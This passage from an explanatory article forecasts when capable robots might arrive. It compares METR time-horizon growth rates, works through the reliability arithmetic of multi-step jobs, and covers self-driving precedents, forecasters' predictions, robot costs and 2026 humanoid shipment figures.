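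The news came out on 13 November, after OpenAI's booth at CoRL was left empty. At the conference, ChinaTalk's team heard speakers and graduate students joke darkly that Astra would put them out of work. The team thought the two companies' announcements could be taken to mean that training specialised robot models may have been a mistake.

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that OpenAI now seems to regard robotics as one more application of general intelligence, like coding or legal work. But he saw a need for small, specialised models, because large ones are slow and run on remote servers, so the robot depends on its network connection.

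People who run robotics companies were more sceptical. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who heads Walden Robotics, argued that such companies already have robots working in places like factories, and that the resulting experience and data help them adapt to each job. Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist, said it wasn't clear that any current model would dominate robotics in the long run.

The blogger ameliakmichael suggests why general models might suddenly overtake specialists. Most robot models contain a small vision-language model that is already good enough to identify objects and understand instructions, so a better general model doesn't automatically make them better. (Yu and colleagues' results with a 552-billion-parameter model suggest that it sometimes does.) But a sufficiently capable general model could help in other ways, by building much more realistic simulators or by working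 out from ordinary video which movements a robot should make. Robots could then improve much faster than trends in robot data suggest. The blogger acknowledges that coding agents hadn't yet sped up robotics dramatically, which may mean that there is no substitute for collecting more real-world data.

General and specialised models may also work together. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest using recordings of the slow general model to train a faster policy, much as π0.7 learned from recordings of specialists. The general model would work out how to do a new job, and a small model on the robot would then do it quickly. The fast policy would still learn by imitation, so it would need enough varied recordings to cope when something went wrong.

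## What the gap implies for when capable robots arrive

Capable robots could arrive within a few years if robots improve as fast as software agents have, but could take more than a decade if they improve only as fast as Tesla's self-driving software did. The best comparison of these rates is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, the non-profit that introduced the time horizon metric earlier that year.

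### How fast different skills improved

METR took nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long each task would take a person. It assumed that an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, following this curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. METR's typical value for β is 0.6. A system with a 100-minute horizon would then succeed 77% of the time at 25-minute tasks, 50% at 100-minute tasks and 35% at 200-minute tasks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

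In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. When models operated websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

METR calculated the Tesla figure differently, using owners' reports of how far their cars drove before a person had to take over. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

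These rates lead to very different forecasts. A tenfold improvement takes 3.32 doublings, which would take 5.5 years at 0.6 doublings a year, or 1.1 years at one doubling every four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, likewise estimates that software horizons grow about tenfold a year, though it predicts that the pace will slow.

Driving is the only one of these skills that involves acting in the physical world, but Tesla's record is weak evidence about robots. It covers one company, and owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead. The faster trends may be biased too, because benchmark tasks usually take few resources to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through RL.

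METR couldn't tell whether skills with very short horizons would catch up, because it had so little data on them. Computer use has since caught up on short tasks. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, compared with 72.4% for people in the original study. The tasks take only minutes, so the result doesn't show that models can do a day's work on a desktop.

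This is mildly encouraging for robots, because the early failures had a similar cause. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failed attempts it sampled, often after the model had made a good plan. However, a model that clicks in the wrong place can usually try again, while a robot can't undo dropping and breaking a glass.

### Has anyone measured a robot's time horizon?

Nobody seems to have measured robots' time horizons as thoroughly as METR measured those of software agents. The closest substitute is *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, in which Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general models control of a real two-armed robot. They tested the models on six tasks from RoboDojo, with 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Models got partial credit, such as 25% for putting one of three objects in a safe.

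The best average score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a translated editorial from The Economist, probably refers to this result when it reports that language models' physical abilities double every two months.

That rate can't continue for long, because the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, and one more doubling would bring it close to 100%. A time horizon has no such upper limit. The trend also covers only four months, and GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts, including its own.

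Models rarely finished a task. Leet and colleagues think the models would have finished more with a larger budget of actions, since they usually identified the right next step. The stronger models mostly failed through mistakes they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Standing bottles upright was much harder, partly because of where the bottles were. Across the nine models, a robot stood one bottle upright in six of 180 attempts and never stood up two.

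Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that the most impressive robot demonstrations involve jobs that take people several minutes at most. It also reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on Benjie Holson's household challenges and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. A reasonable guess is therefore that robots currently have a 50% horizon of about three minutes for jobs they have trained on. It would be shorter for an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar home.

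### Twenty steps at 99% each

A 50% success rate is useful for measuring progress, but few people would buy a laundry robot that failed half the time. Long jobs also require each step to be very reliable. If a job has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the job 36% of the time. To complete 99% of jobs, it would need to succeed at each step 99.95% of the time.

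This calculation assumes that every failure is final and that failures are independent. If the robot notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, the effect is the same as making one-tenth as many. Its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes 98% of jobs.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar point about software agents in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan stressed what he calls the capability–reliability gap, meaning that a system may be able to do a task long before it can do it dependably. Cotra replied that unreliable systems may lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors, and could become reliable quickly once they have them. Apple's experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 give her view some support, since the model often corrected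 itself. But it succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, and at that rate it would have only a 47% chance of completing 20 such jobs in a row.

A rough calculation shows how much reliability matters to forecasts. Suppose a robot fails at a constant rate and has a 50% horizon of three minutes. For it to do the same three-minute job 99% of the time, its horizon has to grow by a factor of

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) = 69

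The table shows how long this goal and two others would take. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for software, and the doubling time for Tesla is 20 months.

| Goal | Growth needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute job, 99% success | 69 times | 2.0 years | 3.6 years | 10.2 years |
| Eight-hour job, 50% success | 160 times | 2.4 years | 4.3 years | 12.2 years |
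| Eight-hour job, 99% success | 11,000 times | 4.5 years | 7.8 years | 22.4 years |

Most buyers would accept a lower standard than the one in the last row. A cleaner can drop a cup during an eight-hour shift and still be worth hiring, and most housework is short jobs that don't depend on one another. The first row is closer to the right standard for a household robot, but the robot has to meet it on hundreds of different jobs in homes that are new to it.

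All these figures assume a steady rate of growth from a starting horizon of three minutes, which is a guess. The choice of growth rate affects them far more than the starting horizon does. If the true horizon were one minute, the forecasts that use a four-month doubling time would be only about six months later.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, the need for high reliability delays useful software agents but doesn't slow their progress. Nobody has shown that the same is true of robots. Holson told Scientific American's Béchard that each step towards making a robot's skill more general, such as using it on a different table with different lighting, seems to take about ten times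 as much data.

### What driverless taxis suggest

Google began its self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2009. According to METR, the company has claimed since 2017 that its cars drive thousands of miles between human interventions. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. The project therefore took 11 years to offer a public service in one area, and four more to open fully in a second large city.

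An impressive self-driving car might still not be ready. If a car needs help once every 5,000 miles and an average trip is 10 miles, it completes 99.8% of trips alone. But if a company offered a million trips a year, its cars would need help 2,000 times, sometimes in fast traffic.

Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory makes warehouse robots, says in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that it's easy to put together a demonstration, and that the real test is whether a robot has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two.

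Narayanan uses self-driving cars as an example of a general speed limit. Developers need time to learn about rare situations by deploying a system in the real world, and people may be reluctant to use it while it still makes mistakes. Cotra thinks developers might avoid much of this delay by training AI on games, code and simulations, where experience is easy to gather. In her illustration, ten million practice attempts at video games might cut the real examples needed for a difficult job from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count against his view.

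Some progress has carried over to robots since then, most clearly in the general models that controlled robot arms in 2026. But those models did mostly tabletop jobs in laboratories, and the speed limit applies to the later stage, when thousands of customers use a product in conditions its developers didn't anticipate.

Household robots could reach the market faster than self-driving taxis did because their mistakes usually do less harm. A robot that can't fold a sheet can put it down and ask for help, whereas a car can't safely stop in the middle of a motorway. But roads have lane markings and standard signs, and almost every driver follows the same basic rules. Kitchens vary much more, and a robot has to touch and move most of what it encounters there.

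### What forecasters have predicted

The table lists some forecasts from 2025 and 2026. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave his forecast in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. UnHerd's *Why people hate humanoid robots* (2026) reports a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) covers the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, gave his view in the Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. The estimate for American homes comes from Infobae's editorial.

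| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | September 2025 | Robots run a household entirely on their own | 2030 (median) |
| Brooks | September 2025 | Humanoids match people at manual work | Not within decades |
| Clark | May 2026 | Two-legged robots start to do useful work alongside tradespeople | By April 2028 |
| Experts at the Beijing conference | August 2026 | Large-scale use of robots, depending on the job | 2029–2034 |
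| Gajewski | Late 2026 | A robot can assemble copies of itself | By late 2028 |
| Experts cited in the editorial | November 2026 | First million humanoids in American homes | 2031–2041 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions. Clark could be right in 2028 if a few robots carry materials for electricians, without contradicting Brooks, who is thinking of robots as skilled as the electricians. A million humanoids in American homes might include many that can only fetch and tidy. Levine's event is the closest to the arrival of capable robots as defined at the start, though it covers only homes. Levine and Brooks do disagree, since a robot that ran a household alone would need much of the dexterity that Brooks doesn't expect for decades.

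Robotics engineers seem to be more cautious than the heads of AI companies. At a conference in China in 2026, thousands of them attended a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no before the debate, and even more voted no after it, according to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. But the question sets a very high bar, because robots could be able to do most ordinary manual tasks in 2050 without having replaced most workers.

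The "five years" in Yicai Global's headline comes from Zhang Jianzhong, chief executive of the chip company Moore Threads, who said that AI models for robots were at least five years behind language models, mainly because they were much smaller and had less data. If the lag stays at exactly five years, robots will have their equivalent of ChatGPT in late 2027. Zhang said most robot models had around 7 billion parameters, but their small size doesn't necessarily mean that robots lag in ability, because a robot can also use a far larger general model, as the experiments with Astra and Opus 5.5 showed.

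Forecasts on the website Metaculus are another indication of how much robotics might delay general AI. In July 2026, the community expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032 and a "weakly general" one in August 2028. The first definition requires the system to complete a robotic assembly task, while the second has no physical requirement. The first is also more demanding in other ways, so the roughly four-year gap isn't necessarily all due to robotics.

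### Forecasts that are already due

Forecasters have tended to be too optimistic about robots' manual skills. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, whose median forecast was that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about 2022. By late 2026, robots could fold shirts fairly reliably, but no independent test seems to have shown one folding as fast as a shop employee.

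The same researchers may have been too pessimistic about two-legged robots, which they expected to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets by about 2028. In April 2026, a humanoid ran Beijing's half-marathon faster than the human world record. The two forecasts fit the earlier finding that training in simulation works much better for walking than for handling objects.

Progress in robot manipulation can also surprise experts. When Holson published his 15 household challenges in September 2025, he thought they would require new advances. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, which he called "wild". But the company had trained its robots for these tasks, using about eight hours of demonstrations just for turning a sock inside out. Holson published a harder list in January 2026, with tasks such as making a bed and hammering a nail. By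 early September 2026, nobody seemed to have announced a solution to any of them.

In 2025, Clark wrote that results from Amazon's specialised warehouse robots should temper short-term expectations for two-legged robots. That caution has held up well so far, since humanoids still do little warehouse work. But he also wrote that he would have to admit he was wrong if two-legged robots arrived together with generally capable AI, and his newer forecast relies on that exception.

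### How AI could speed robotics up

If Patel is right that current hardware is mostly adequate, robots could improve suddenly. Phillip Isola of MIT writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that if language models can competently control robots, every robot with an internet connection becomes a tool the models could use.

AI could also speed up the research. According to ameliakmichael, an advanced model might invent new ways to train robots or generate their data, as well as build better simulators.

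Cotra gives a reason such an improvement might come with little warning. AI companies may concentrate on automating their own research, including research on hardware, and put off difficult products that would be much easier to build later. Robots could then seem to make little progress for years before improving very quickly. Narayanan considers this unlikely because he thinks much of the learning has to come from real use.

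A third possibility is that robots speed up their own progress by collecting training data as they work. One Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gains new videos, the Hindustan Times reports. If each robot worked ten hours a day, the fleet would record 36.5 million hours a year, more than 36 times the total that Maniformer claims to have collected. People could take over remotely when a robot got stuck, so customers might pay for the robots before the software was fully ready. But the extra data would be much less useful if all 10,000 robots did the same few jobs.

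The argument about AI research is the hardest to assess because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Better AI can help write code and design experiments, but it can't make a durability test finish early. Reflex, a robot maker in New York, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend per second, testing a single wire would take 231 days.

### Cost, safety and working hours

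Even a robot with excellent software might not be worth buying. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for 2 to 4 hours on a charge, while a working shift lasts 8 to 12. Factories also need very little downtime. At 99% reliability, a factory loses about five hours of production a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, and stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many industrial customers therefore want 99.99%, which would cut the loss to about three minutes. The humanoid maker Agility has reportedly reached this level in some specific jobs, but not with general-purpose robots.

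A robot that often needs help can still make money if each mistake is cheap to fix. CleanTechnica's *the humanoid robot market is smaller than it looks* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs 30 seconds of human attention every ten minutes. This takes up 5% of a worker's time, or $1.50 an hour at a wage of $30 an hour. CleanTechnica argues that such a robot isn't autonomous in any economic sense. But if the robot saves $10 an hour in labour, its owner still keeps $8.50 of that before other costs.

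Slowness is often a bigger problem. Южаков (2026), who founded the Russian robot maker Promobot, writes that humanoids at a training centre in Liuzhou, China, did simple jobs such as sorting boxes at about 20% of human speed. Meanwhile, hardware prices have fallen quickly. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree dropped 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000).

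Suppose a $23,000 robot works ten hours a day, 300 days a year, and lasts two years (invented figures). Its purchase price comes to about $3.80 per hour. Adding $1.50 per hour for human help brings the cost to $5.30, leaving out repairs and electricity. At 20% of human speed, the robot needs five hours to do an hour's work, so the work costs about $27, only slightly less than the $30 wage. Halving the robot's price would lower this to about $17, and doubling its speed would lower it to about $13.

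The AI can cost more than the robot. Leet and colleagues' figures imply that their fastest set-up, which used GPT-6 Astra, cost about $245 per hour to run. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $5.50 per hour but completed only about a quarter as many steps in that time. These costs may matter less in a few years, since the lowest cost per completed step fell by a factor of 6.2 in under two months.

A robot strong enough to lift heavy loads can also injure someone, so companies may start with weaker machines and lighter work. In an editorial, Infobae expects the robot revolution to start at home for this reason, and because few people will object to robots taking over chores like loading the dishwasher. But factories are more predictable than homes, and they already employ people to supervise and repair machines. Shaun Edwards argues in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (2026)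 that the main obstacle there is cost, not intelligence. BMW plans to deploy a new humanoid from Figure at its South Carolina plant after a trial of an earlier model.

### What the robots of 2026 were used for

Sales are growing quickly, but mostly for purposes other than manual work. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to an estimate by Counterpoint Research in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use:

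- **Entertainment, research, education and data collection:** over 60%
- **Guiding visitors and helping in shops:** about 19%
- **Manufacturing:** 13%
- **Warehouses and logistics:** 5%

Manufacturing and warehouses together therefore received about 4,000 robots worldwide, some of them for trials. Even the total number shipped is uncertain. 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 shipments from China alone in the same six months. The two organisations may define a humanoid or a shipment differently.

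Another 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, bringing Counterpoint's total for the year to over 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 for the whole year will probably be right, since only another 12,000 would have to ship in the last quarter. Most of the growth came from robots that greet and guide people in places like theme parks. Factories and warehouses were still testing humanoids.

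The Chinese company Galbot's pharmacy robots are a better sign of progress because customers depend on their work. They operate in more than two dozen cities, and Galbot claims they pick the right product over 95% of the time. But when a reporter from Understanding AI watched one in a warehouse in May, it took about 40 seconds per item, and the company had to train it on every new product. Galbot said its newer robots worked twice as fast.

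Part of the demand depends on public money and investors' hopes. Южаков writes that Chinese state bodies spent at least $230 million on robots, training systems and demonstration projects in the first half of the year. Venture investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in the first 11 months, or about $240,000 for each robot expected to ship in 2026. Sales could fall if these buyers and investors lose patience before the robots become useful.

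If they don't, production could grow fast enough to support the more optimistic forecasts. Counterpoint expects shipments in 2026 to be about 3.1 times those in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring annual shipments to about 1.5 million in 2029. Factories would then be making enough humanoids to put a million in American homes in the early 2030s, although most current models couldn't do the housework. An earlier sign will come in the first half of 2027, when Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, consumer electronics and car manufacturing. Repeat orders from those customers would be better evidence than any demonstration, because a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.
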